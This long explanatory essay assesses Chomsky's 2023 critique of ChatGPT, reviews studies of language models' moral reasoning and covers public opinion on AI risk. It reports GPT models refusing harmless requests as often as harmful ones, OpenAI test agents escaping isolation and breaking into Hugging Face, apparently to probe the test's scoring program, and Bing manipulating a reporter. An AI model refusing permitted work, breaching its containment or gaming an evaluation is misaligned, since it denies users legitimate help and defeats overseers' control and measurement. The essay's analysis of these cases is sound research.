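A smaller set of 150 scenarios bears more directly on the essay, because it tests whether models can reason from a given theory. Models averaged 65.9% with Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% with Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. They averaged 58.0% with Aristotle's ethics of virtue and 56.7% with David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain between self-interested people. So models can reason from moral principles to some extent, but the essay also requires a thinker to criticise those principles, which this test does not measure.

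### The same dilemma in different words

A chatbot contradicts itself if it answers no when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and no again when she asks whether she should keep quiet about it. A 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found a general bias of this kind in models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models answered "no" more often than "yes" even when the two versions of a situation were logically identical, and that they favoured inaction over action.

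Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". An answer that depends on such a label doesn't come from a moral principle. Oh and Demberg argue from this result that earlier conclusions about models' moral preferences cannot be upheld.

People's moral judgments are inconsistent too. Krügel and colleagues cite research in which people made contradictory judgments when a description changed in morally irrelevant ways. The title of Cheung's study calls the models' biases "amplified", which suggests that they differ from human biases in degree. Inconsistency alone therefore cannot prove that a system has no moral reasoning, because by that standard most people would have none either.

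Models seem to be more consistent at noticing what matters morally than at choosing between options. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an early study from Lazar's group, used only twelve cases. Judges rated the models' analyses at least as highly as people's, but the models' advantage tended to shrink when the researchers added irrelevant detail. The group then built 1,000 cases for *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) and found that capable models picked out much the same moral features with and without distractions, while a very small model did not. This test measures consistency, so a model that overlooked the same victim every time would still pass.

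Lazar's group also tested whether a model's moral judgments are coherent. They took statements with one morally relevant feature, such as the size of a benefit, wrote seven versions of each, from weak to strong, and had the models choose between statements. Lazar reports that the models' preferences were less coherent than earlier research had suggested. Preferences can also change between releases. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian in a newer version.

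### Moral competence and its imitation

A model can also be consistent by repeating what it has read. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities addressed this problem in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, or producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, or producing them because of the morally relevant considerations, as co-author and philosopher Joshua May explained to his university's magazine (UAB Reporter (2026)).

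One proposal is to test models on cases that are unlikely to be in their training text, such as one about artificial insemination in which a child's father is also the child's half-brother. Researchers would then change one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the model's verdict, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. Each case should also appear in several formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers when the same question was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended.

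These tests cannot identify the right answer where cultures disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models matched people's judgments on dilemmas where most people agreed. Where people disagreed, the models relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations, partly because the models rated good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

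May told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems have moral competence, but that future ones might. He also said that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". If we lack such tests, we should be as cautious about denying the capacity as about asserting it. The more pessimistic *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) says in its subtitle that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It proposes measuring the structure of the agents' judgments instead of comparing those judgments with people's. *Position* (2026) says that researchers have mostly tested whether models share human moral priorities, and have paid too little attention to whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice.

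### Acting on a judgment

"Blind Refusal", a study by Lazar's group, comes closest to testing the essay's dilemma. The group wrote requests for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules in cases where helping would harm nobody, and mixed in requests that a model ought to refuse. A model that reasons about rules should help with the first kind and decline the second.

OpenAI's GPT models refused harmless and harmful requests at nearly the same high rate. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with most of the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones. These products, released years after the essay, showed the two failures it described, undergenerating and overgenerating. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two kinds of request noticeably better, although Lazar thinks every model was too ready to enforce bad rules. Their partial success is evidence against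 the essay's statement that such systems are "constitutionally unable" to find a balance, but it is weaker than a mathematical proof because Lazar's group had to decide which rules were bad.

Lazar attributes the GPT models' refusals to training rather than a lack of ability. He suspects the cause is the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which he says "intentionally instructs the models to be toadies". Anthropic started with a short list of principles, which it called a constitution, and later replaced it with a much longer document about the character it wants Claude to have. Lazar describes OpenAI's approach as legalistic and says Anthropic's leaves more room for open-ended moral reasoning. He argues that no set of rules can cover everything an AI agent might face, so the agent has to interpret whatever its developer writes.

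Lazar saw the difference when he asked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude to find people who had sought advice online about getting around unjust rules. Codex refused. Claude raised concerns, then helped once he had answered them. Claude may have been responding to his reasons, but a single conversation can't distinguish that from giving in to any persistent user. Gemini's results also complicate the explanation, because it did well too, even though Lazar says Google's training seems less focused on moral reasoning than Anthropic's.

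The documents support Aaronson's point that developers choose how far a model may go. They also change what the essay's criticism applies to, because a model that has to interpret broad principles is closer to the essay's idea of moral thinking than one that avoids controversial topics. But a company chose the principles, and a model that applies them well has not yet shown that it can criticise them.

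Deciding whether to help someone who asks is also a narrow kind of action. AI agents took unauthorised actions in 2026, and a model that answers ethical questions well may still behave badly when it works on its own.

### Caring

A commenter on Aaronson's blog argued that ChatGPT could not be moral because it "lacks the capacity to *care*". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

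None of the tests above measures whether a model cares. Readers who rate compassion judge the wording of an answer, and a model can refuse a harmful request because of its training without any concern for the victim. ChatGPT said it had no feelings, and a later model might say that it cares, but neither statement is evidence either way because developers can train a model to produce both.

Philosophers also disagree about how much caring matters to moral judgment. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment depends on feeling, so a machine that felt nothing could only imitate it, however good its reasons were. Lazar asks whether a machine that judged well without feeling anything would be a counterexample to their view. If it would, the essay is wrong to infer a lack of moral thinking from indifference.

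### How the moral claim scores

The claim is partly right about the ChatGPT of early 2023. ChatGPT had no stable position on sacrificing one person to save five, as we would expect of a program without firm principles. But it did sometimes take a stand, and the Mars conversation doesn't show whether it was unable to take one there or had been instructed not to, so "born of unintelligence" was a guess about the cause.

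Chomsky's claim is partly false if it is about what machine-learning systems can do in principle, because they can give relevant moral reasons and apply a theory to a new case. The "Blind Refusal" results suggest that some can also balance helpfulness with restraint, though the evidence is thin. Models are still inconsistent, but the studies give no reason to think this is permanent. *MoReBench* graded only models from 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Nobody has tested whether a machine could care about right and wrong.

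The evidence mostly supports the essay's claim if it means that models do not reach moral judgments as people do. Both people and models contradict themselves when a dilemma is reworded, but models do so more, and they draw on fewer values where people disagree. The deepest difference may be that models do not care, but the essay inferred this from answers that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give.

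## How dismissals of ability were read as judgments of danger

Chomsky and colleagues began their essay by calling advances in AI cause for "both concern and optimism". They worried that machine learning would "degrade our science and debase our ethics" by building "a fundamentally flawed conception of language and knowledge" into technology. On this view, people do the damage themselves when they accept predictions in place of explanations, or a neutral summary in place of a moral judgment.

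This danger depends on how popular the programs are, and even a program with little ability can be popular. The essay complains that "so much money and attention" goes to "so little a thing". According to The Conversation, Chomsky also worried that the popularity of chatbots would delay work on other designs. A reader who agreed with the essay's low assessment of ChatGPT therefore had more reason to worry about its influence. The essay does not mention job losses or machines that escape human control.

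### Two news reports

Some readers still found the essay reassuring. Noor Al-Sibai's article for the technology site Futurism, "Noam Chomsky: AI Isn't Coming For Us All, You Idiots", summarised it under the label "Relax". The article left out the fear about science and ethics. It also claimed that Chomsky had compared headlines about AI taking jobs to a tragicomedy by Jorge Luis Borges, but the essay had mentioned Borges in connection with the money and attention that chatbots were getting.

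Al-Sibai concluded that it was "impossible" for "these AIs" to take over the world, given their "absolute lack of human-like understanding". The words "these AIs" may limit the claim to the chatbots of 2023, but the headline has no such limit. Chomsky's essay allowed that machines might one day surpass human minds, but did not discuss what such machines would do.

Tristan Bove's (2023) report for Fortune, *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'*, used the phrase "banality of evil" in the rest of its headline. Bove warned that chatbots could spread conspiracy theories and push users into dangerous decisions, and recalled that Microsoft's Bing had tried to persuade a reporter to leave his wife. But he also inferred that if AI could never weigh in on moral arguments, it might remain "a toy and occasional tool". This forecast makes the same leap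 from how a program thinks to how much it can do.

Other readers discussed only the comparison with children. Boing Boing (2023) described a toddler who calls out "Where are me?!" during hide-and-seek. He has far less language to learn from than ChatGPT, but he is trying to communicate. This contrast may well be right about minds, but no conclusion about safety follows from it.

The headlines in Futurism and Fortune named only Chomsky. Eight weeks later, in *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For*, he told C. J. Polychroniou (2023) that the credit belonged to "the actual author, Jeffrey Watumull". Chomsky said that he and Roberts had been consultants who agreed with the essay but did not write it.

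### Chomsky on the risks of AI

Chomsky discussed the risks of AI in at least three interviews that spring. In April, he told the sociologist Ramin Mirfakhraie (2023), in *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, that "the threats are real enough" and that he doubted there was any practical way to contain them. The best defence he could think of was education in critical thinking. In the same interview he said that language models could not, even in principle, shed light on how people acquire language, and he evidently saw no conflict between this view and his view of the threats.

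Polychroniou asked him whether the lack of a moral faculty made AI less of a threat. Chomsky answered that AI engineering "can pose severe threats" unless people control it carefully. He imagined a hospital that automated patient care, with nobody there to catch the inevitable errors. He also imagined a missile-defence system whose warnings no human evaluated, which he thought would end civilisation. He listed disinformation and defamation among the harms of existing chatbots, and said fake images and voices made them worse. He sympathised with attempts at control but suspected that "the genie is out of the bottle".

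In *Chomsky, A Livable Future Is Possible*, a review of a book of Chomsky's interviews, Steele (2024) attributed the "severe threats" to the programs' lack of a moral faculty. Futurism had inferred that the programs were safe because of what they lacked. Steele's reading is closer to Chomsky's examples, in which people come to harm because a machine has no judgment.

In June, the broadcaster Piers Morgan asked Chomsky about a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, that AI could learn how to kill people within two years. Chomsky called this "mostly science fiction", according to The News International. He allowed that AI might one day "move on independently", but thought this too remote to take very seriously compared with climate change and nuclear war. The newspaper nevertheless opened its report with the possibility of independent AI, an emphasis as misleading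 as Futurism's but in the opposite direction.

Chomsky came closest to the view Futurism had attributed to him when he dismissed killer AI, but he gave a different reason, that other catastrophes were nearer. In ranking them, he also treated AI and nuclear war as separate dangers, although his own example, a missile-defence system that no human checks, is a way for AI to start a nuclear war.

### From "does not understand" to "not dangerous"

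The reassuring reading of the essay rests on a short argument:

1. Programs like ChatGPT do not understand the world as people do.
2. They therefore cannot do much.
3. They are therefore not dangerous.

Linguists disagree about whether the programs understand anything. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of the linguist Emily Bender, describes a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected words with things.

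Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, told Weil that this idea of meaning was too narrow. He proposed that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears, and a language model certainly learns those.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, took a position between the two. In the 1960s he wrote a program that assembled random sentences, and asked himself why its words had no meaning when his own did. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast episode, he told Amy Jo Kim that symbols gain meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. He thought chatbots now did this "a great deal", although ChatGPT had also offered a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. He said that calling all their output meaningless was "misleading and misled".

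A program that understands nothing can still be unsafe to trust. Even if Bender is right, her octopus is a danger to the islander, who relies on it because it sounds like a friend.

The inference from a lack of understanding to a lack of ability is weaker than the claim that the models lack understanding, and Chomsky himself rejected it. When Polychroniou asked whether programs would surpass human capabilities, he replied that if this meant performance, the answer was "definitely yes". He cited calculators, chess programs and software that helps scientists study protein folding. He also compared language models to airline pilots, whose navigation skill tells us nothing about how insects navigate. He meant this as a criticism of the models as science, but it is compatible with their performing well.

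This answer is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that the differences from human thought "place significant limitations on what these programs can do". Michael Albert and Arash Kolahi had already questioned that statement in a March 2023 ZNetwork article. They accepted that a program could pass for a person in conversation without thinking like one, and asked whether the difference would matter. It often doesn't affect how dangerous a program is, because a forged message does its damage if the victim believes it, however the program produced it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are further evidence that ability can grow a long way without a human way of thinking.

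The last step, from low ability to low danger, fails whenever the harm comes from mistakes. Take two imaginary medical chatbots. One is wrong 20% of the time, and 1,000 people ask it a question:

1,000 × 0.20 = 200 wrong answers

The other is wrong only 1% of the time, but because it is so good, ten million people ask it a question:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 wrong answers

The stronger chatbot gives 500 times as many wrong answers. It may still do more good than harm, depending on how serious the mistakes are and what advice people would otherwise have had. Both the weaker chatbot and the stronger one can hurt people, and we can't tell from the error rate alone which will do more harm.

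Low ability does protect against some dangers. A program that cannot find a weakness in a computer network cannot break into it unaided, and one that loses track of a plan after a few steps will not take over the world. Al-Sibai was probably right that the chatbots of March 2023 would not take over the world. But that protection ends once chatbots gain the abilities they lacked, and an article that tells readers to relax gives them no reason to check later whether this has happened.

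### The break-in at Hugging Face

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

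The break-in is strong evidence against the idea that systems built on language models cannot do much, at least in computer security. It also clearly harmed an outside company. But it does not show whether the agents understood what they were doing as a human hacker would, because the attack could have succeeded either way. It also does not show whether they recognised that the attack was wrong. The break-in happened partly because OpenAI's isolation measures did not work.

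### The quarrel of March 2023

The readers who argued over the essay in the week it appeared did not divide into those who thought little of language models and those who feared them, though Aaronson at first expected roughly this division. He took Chomsky to be speaking for people who considered the models "a laughable fad", and compared these people to the Jesuit astronomers who, in the popular story, refused to look through Galileo's telescope. Three days after publication he added, with "astonishment and delight", that many experts opposed to language models were refusing to defend the essay.

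Bender was one of those experts. She had helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for programs that, in her view, stitch words together without meaning. Yet she wrote on Twitter that Chomsky had got it largely wrong, and that the debate over an innate universal grammar was "completely beside the point". Marcus complained that she gave no argument for this, and correctly pointed out that she agreed with Chomsky that the models were a poor account of language. But her remark makes sense because innate grammar has little bearing on her main concern, which, according to Weil, was what happens when people forget that a chatbot is not human.

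Manning, objecting from the opposite side, thought it sad that Chomsky, a profound innovator in his youth, was "now conservatively trying to block exciting new approaches". Aaronson added the comment to his post on 12 March. In it, Manning was defending a research programme and did not mention danger.

Marcus, the essay's most energetic defender, scored the contest four to nil for Chomsky. He accused Aaronson of misdescribing Chomsky's career by calling him the intellectual godfather of a failed effort to build talking machines. Aaronson replied to similar complaints that he knew Chomsky had never worked on AI, and meant only that one faction in the field treated Chomsky as an authority. But even Marcus found the essay overwritten, and he did not read it as reassurance. He thought it should probably have "warned more about the negative applications".

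Despite their insults, Marcus and Aaronson agreed that language models could do harm, though Marcus thought the models were unreliable and Aaronson thought they were powerful. Aaronson had joined OpenAI to work on AI safety because he expected language models to change the world "for good and ill" and wanted to help prevent their misuse. A commenter called manorba complained that most people saw only two possibilities for each model: "either it's a useless stochastic parrot or skynet", the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

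### Ability and danger as separate questions

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same distinction in August 2026, on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. When the host, Steven Strogatz, asked about the split between AI "doomers" and optimists, Mitchell replied that people also split over whether AI is smarter than humans or nowhere near human-like intelligence. The best-known critics and commentators hold several different combinations of views on these two questions.

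Bender considers the models very harmful even though she rates their ability low. According to Weil, she warned that programs made to mimic people risk extreme harms. Her opinion of the industry's claims had not softened by 2025, when she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book against those claims.

For Marcus, the danger comes from the unreliability itself. He shared a stage with Chomsky in 2022, at an event covered in Web Summit's *'Playing with fancy toys'*, where Chomsky said he saw no point to GPT "beyond helping some student fake an exam". Marcus predicted that 2023 would bring the first death attributable to a chatbot. He remains sceptical about ability, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

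The psychologist Steven Pinker found ChatGPT impressive but prone to "making stuff up", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). His best-known argument against fears of an AI takeover does not depend on such limits. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that these fears confuse intelligence with motivation, since a very intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone. If he is right, even a highly capable machine could be safe. But his argument is about machines that seek power, and it does little to rule out harm from mistakes or from people who misuse machines.

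In a February 2023 New Yorker essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that has lost detail. In a second essay that May, he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, because both can help executives cut jobs and avoid the blame. Executives can use AI this way even if it reproduces the web imprecisely.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest to the inference Futurism drew. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of a threat to human survival was nonsense and that current systems were less intelligent than a cat. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). But he has also argued that engineers could build much cleverer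 machines that are controllable, so low ability is not his only reason for dismissing the threat.

| | Ability of language models | Danger | Date of the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Chomsky | Performance may surpass people's, without human competence | Real from misuse and automation; takeover remote | 2023 |
| Emily Bender | Low; fluent text without meaning | High, and already present | 2023, 2025 |
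| Gary Marcus | Useful but unreliable | High, because people rely on them | 2022–23; on ability also 2026 |
| Steven Pinker | Impressive but error-prone | Low for takeover; clever machines need not want power | 2018, 2023 |
| Ted Chiang | Limited; a blurry copy of the web | High, through the way companies use them | 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | Limited; no path to human-level intelligence | Low for human survival | 2024; on ability also 2026 |
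| Douglas Hofstadter | High and rising quickly | Possibly the eclipse of humanity | 2023 |

Bender, Chiang and LeCun all rate the models' ability low, but only LeCun is reassuring about danger. He is talking about human survival, while Bender and Chiang are talking about harm to people now. A reader could not have worked out how worried each of them was from their opinion of ChatGPT's intelligence alone. Pinker, Chiang and Hofstadter made their statements before the first reasoning models, so they were not assessing the systems of 2026.

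Hofstadter is the one who publicly changed his mind. When GPT-3 was the state of the art, he called neural networks' achievements "astonishing" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, but explained why he thought the networks were not conscious. By 2023 he was less sure. He told Kim that if a chatbot's words had meaning, then it had ideas, and if it had ideas, it was thinking and had "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it current systems were.

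His fear of machines grew along with his estimate of their ability. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he said he felt that machines would soon overtake humanity and leave it "in the dust". Part of him expected this in five years, part in 20, and part had no idea when. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, and that even if it didn't, it might make people insignificant.

Like Futurism, Hofstadter linked danger to understanding, but he drew the opposite conclusion because he had come to believe that the machines understood. His inference is no more reliable than Futurism's, since a system could think and be harmless. He also pointed to accelerating progress, which had caught him and many others "completely off guard". That concern does not depend on whether machines are conscious, since people who cannot predict what a technology will be able to do next year will find it hard to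 prepare for the harm it might cause.

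## Whether the dismissals moved public opinion

The dismissals of language models could have made the public less worried only if people came across them, believed them and then judged AI less dangerous than they otherwise would have. The last step is the hardest to check because it depends on what the same people would have thought if Chomsky, Bender and the other critics had said nothing.

A randomised trial could test this for a single text. Researchers would give the essay to half the participants and an unrelated article to the other half, then ask everyone how capable and how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose that half the public calls AI dangerous and that reading the essay lowers this share by ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the researchers would need about

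2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392

people in each group. This would be a small study, but no trial of the essay has come to light, and neither has a trial of the descriptions "stochastic parrot" or "autocomplete". The available evidence is indirect. It comes from opinion polls and from experiments with other texts.

### Concern before and after the essay

Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

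| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between the first two of these surveys, and the essay appeared during that period. In November 2021, 37% had been more concerned than excited, though the wording was slightly different. Nearly all the change in five years therefore happened in under eight months, and people became more worried rather than reassured.

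The essay may still have reassured some people, since concern might have risen by 15 or 16 points without it. But any reassuring effect was much weaker than whatever was alarming people. Pew's question is also only a loose measure of the belief at issue, because the essay gave readers a reason for concern.

YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a similar jump in Britain, where the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly in 2023, after six years of tracking.

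### Concern about extinction

YouGov has asked Americans the more specific question of how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. In November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was 36% a year later, in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults. YouGov reports that it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June.

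The ten-point fall in concern between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be sampling error, and it is the only stretch of polling consistent with the dismissals having reassured people. But it is weak evidence that they did. YouGov first asked the question 26 days after the essay appeared, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. In that first poll, the question also followed two others, which may have influenced the answers. People may also have grown less alarmed simply because time passed without a disaster. Concern rose again in 2025, the year Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con*, so continued scepticism from well-known critics did not keep it down.

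The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. People may say they are concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. An argument that current programs lack understanding might therefore change someone's estimate of the odds without changing their answer.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Fortune had called Chomsky an "iconic leftist intellectual", and he published in a newspaper with many liberal readers. If his essay had a lasting calming effect on any large group, it would most likely have been liberals, yet their concern rose by 19 points.

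Other polls from 2026 cannot extend these trends because they used different questions:

- In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is a much easier statement to agree with than YouGov's.
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).
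- In a June survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, reports Lakshya Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

### Support for regulation

Most Americans favoured regulating AI well before the incidents of 2026, according to polls cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 75% of 1,099 adult citizens wanted more regulation and only 4% wanted less. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

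In its spring survey, YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks. For complex ethical decisions, 58% thought AI was worse and 22% thought it was at least as good. Opinion was more divided on scientific research, where 39% thought AI was worse and 43% thought it was at least as good. Most Americans therefore shared Chomsky's low opinion of AI on ethics, whether or not they had heard of his essay.

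These figures can be used to check whether a low opinion of AI leads people to see no need for action. If 58% think AI is worse than professionals at ethical decisions and 75% want more regulation, the share who hold both views must be at least

58% + 75% − 100% = 33%

At least a third of Americans therefore doubt AI's moral ability and also want tighter control of it. They may well want more regulation because of that doubt. Some other people may have relaxed after hearing that AI cannot think, but many who doubt AI's ability do not conclude that it poses little danger.

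### What people think a chatbot does

A Searchlight Institute survey, discussed in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), suggests that the "autocomplete" description has not spread widely. The survey asked what AI is doing when it answers a prompt, and only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a human writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

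Guessing at random among four options would give the right answer 25% of the time, so the survey gives little evidence that people have learned the description. But it only tests whether people know a fact that both sides of the argument accept. Hinton and Bender would both pick the right answer, although they disagree about what follows from it.

According to *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, interviewees in the United States and India lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots work, so they used human words such as "thinking" and "reading". This is some evidence that the critics' preferred language has not caught on, although people may say a chatbot "thinks" as loosely as they say it of a chess computer.

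To test whether these beliefs are linked to concern about AI's dangers, researchers would have to compare how concerned people are when they think chatbots predict words and when they think chatbots look up answers. No such comparison has been found. The closest evidence is a YouGov survey from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, in which 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. This is the opposite of what we would expect if learning how chatbots work reassured people. However, people often overrate their knowledge, and those who worry about AI may read more about it.

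Surveys designed to explain attitudes to AI often examine factors other than dismissals like Chomsky's. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for instance, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study how support for slowing AI development related to perceived risk and to trust in government, AI companies and the technology itself.

### How far one opinion piece can reach

Opinion pieces do change minds. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, ran two experiments, one on the public and one on an elite sample. They randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces or none, then asked about their policy views immediately and in later surveys. They enrolled 3,567 people through an online tool, according to Morton (2018) in *Weird Science*.

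The op-eds shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which Coppock and colleagues also express as 10 to 20 percentage points. The gap between readers and non-readers shrank by about half in the first ten days and then changed little up to day 30, according to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018). A later *Errata* note lists ten corrections to the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.

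We can use these results to estimate how much a piece could move a national average:

national shift = share of adults reached × effect on each person reached

Nobody has published a readership figure for Chomsky's essay, so the readership shares in this table are assumptions for illustration. The first row uses 15 points, the middle of the range found by Coppock and colleagues, and the other rows use 7.5 to allow for the effect fading.

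| Imagined case | Share reached | Effect on those reached | National shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay, in its first days | 2% | 15 points | 0.3 points |
| The essay, a month later | 2% | 7.5 points | 0.15 points |
| The essay and news reports about it | 10% | 7.5 points | 0.75 points |
| Years of "autocomplete" and "parrot" talk | 40% | 7.5 points | 3 points |

Two per cent of American adults is about five million people, a generous estimate of how many one guest essay reached. Even so, the shift would be far too small for Pew to detect. The shift in the last row would be just large enough to appear in a comparison of two Pew surveys, but only if nothing else changed public opinion between them.

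These estimates are probably too high, because they are based on how much a typical opinion piece changes views on its own subject. The essay denied that ChatGPT was intelligent but never argued that AI is safe, and Coppock and colleagues found very small and insignificant effects on issues that a piece did not argue about. On this evidence, readers would have changed their minds about ChatGPT's intelligence but hardly changed their views on danger. Al-Sibai's article in Futurism is more likely to have reassured readers, because it told them to relax.

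A second caution is that the researchers chose what participants in the experiment read, whereas people ordinarily choose for themselves. Many who opened Chomsky's essay presumably agreed with him already.

Repetition could have a larger effect than any single article. *Tabloid media campaigns and public opinion* concludes that a campaigning English tabloid shaped its readers' Euroscepticism in the long run. The study uses the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989 to separate the newspaper's influence from the views its readers already held. Unlike a newspaper campaigning on one issue, however, the critics of language models did not send a consistent message, because they disagreed about how dangerous the models were.

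### Experiments with texts about AI

The experiment that came closest to testing the "autocomplete" description tested human-like wording. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each, one referring to how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions. The analysis covered 815 Americans who had passed a reading test, including 97 who instead read articles warning of catastrophe.

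Hou and colleagues judged the results by Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. Their 13 measures included whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society. When they combined the results for both technologies, 12 measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures favoured no difference, five were inconclusive, and one, on whether AI will match human teachers, weakly favoured an effect.

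The warnings did change people's views. After reading them, participants thought AI's impact on society was worse (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). The second result is less reliable because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the measure closest to fears of an AI takeover.

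Hou and colleagues infer that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If that is right, describing a chatbot as a mechanism will do little to calm people, while an article that argues that AI is harmless might. But they tested neutral explanations in a single session, and none of their texts argued that language models are incapable. They also acknowledge that small effects could accumulate over years of exposure.

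Researchers have also tested whether one worry about AI displaces another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) compared different ways of presenting AI's risks in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Concern about present problems stayed high even after people had read dramatic warnings. Hoes said that people consistently put current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase, but notes that anyone who uses it is unlikely to have been biased in favour of the finding.

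Testing the effect of language model critics on public opinion would require the reverse experiment, in which people read about present harms and then say how much they fear extinction. If reading about present harms does not reduce that fear, Bender's warnings about chatbots probably did not calm people about the distant future. Hoes and Gilardi's findings make this more plausible but do not settle it.

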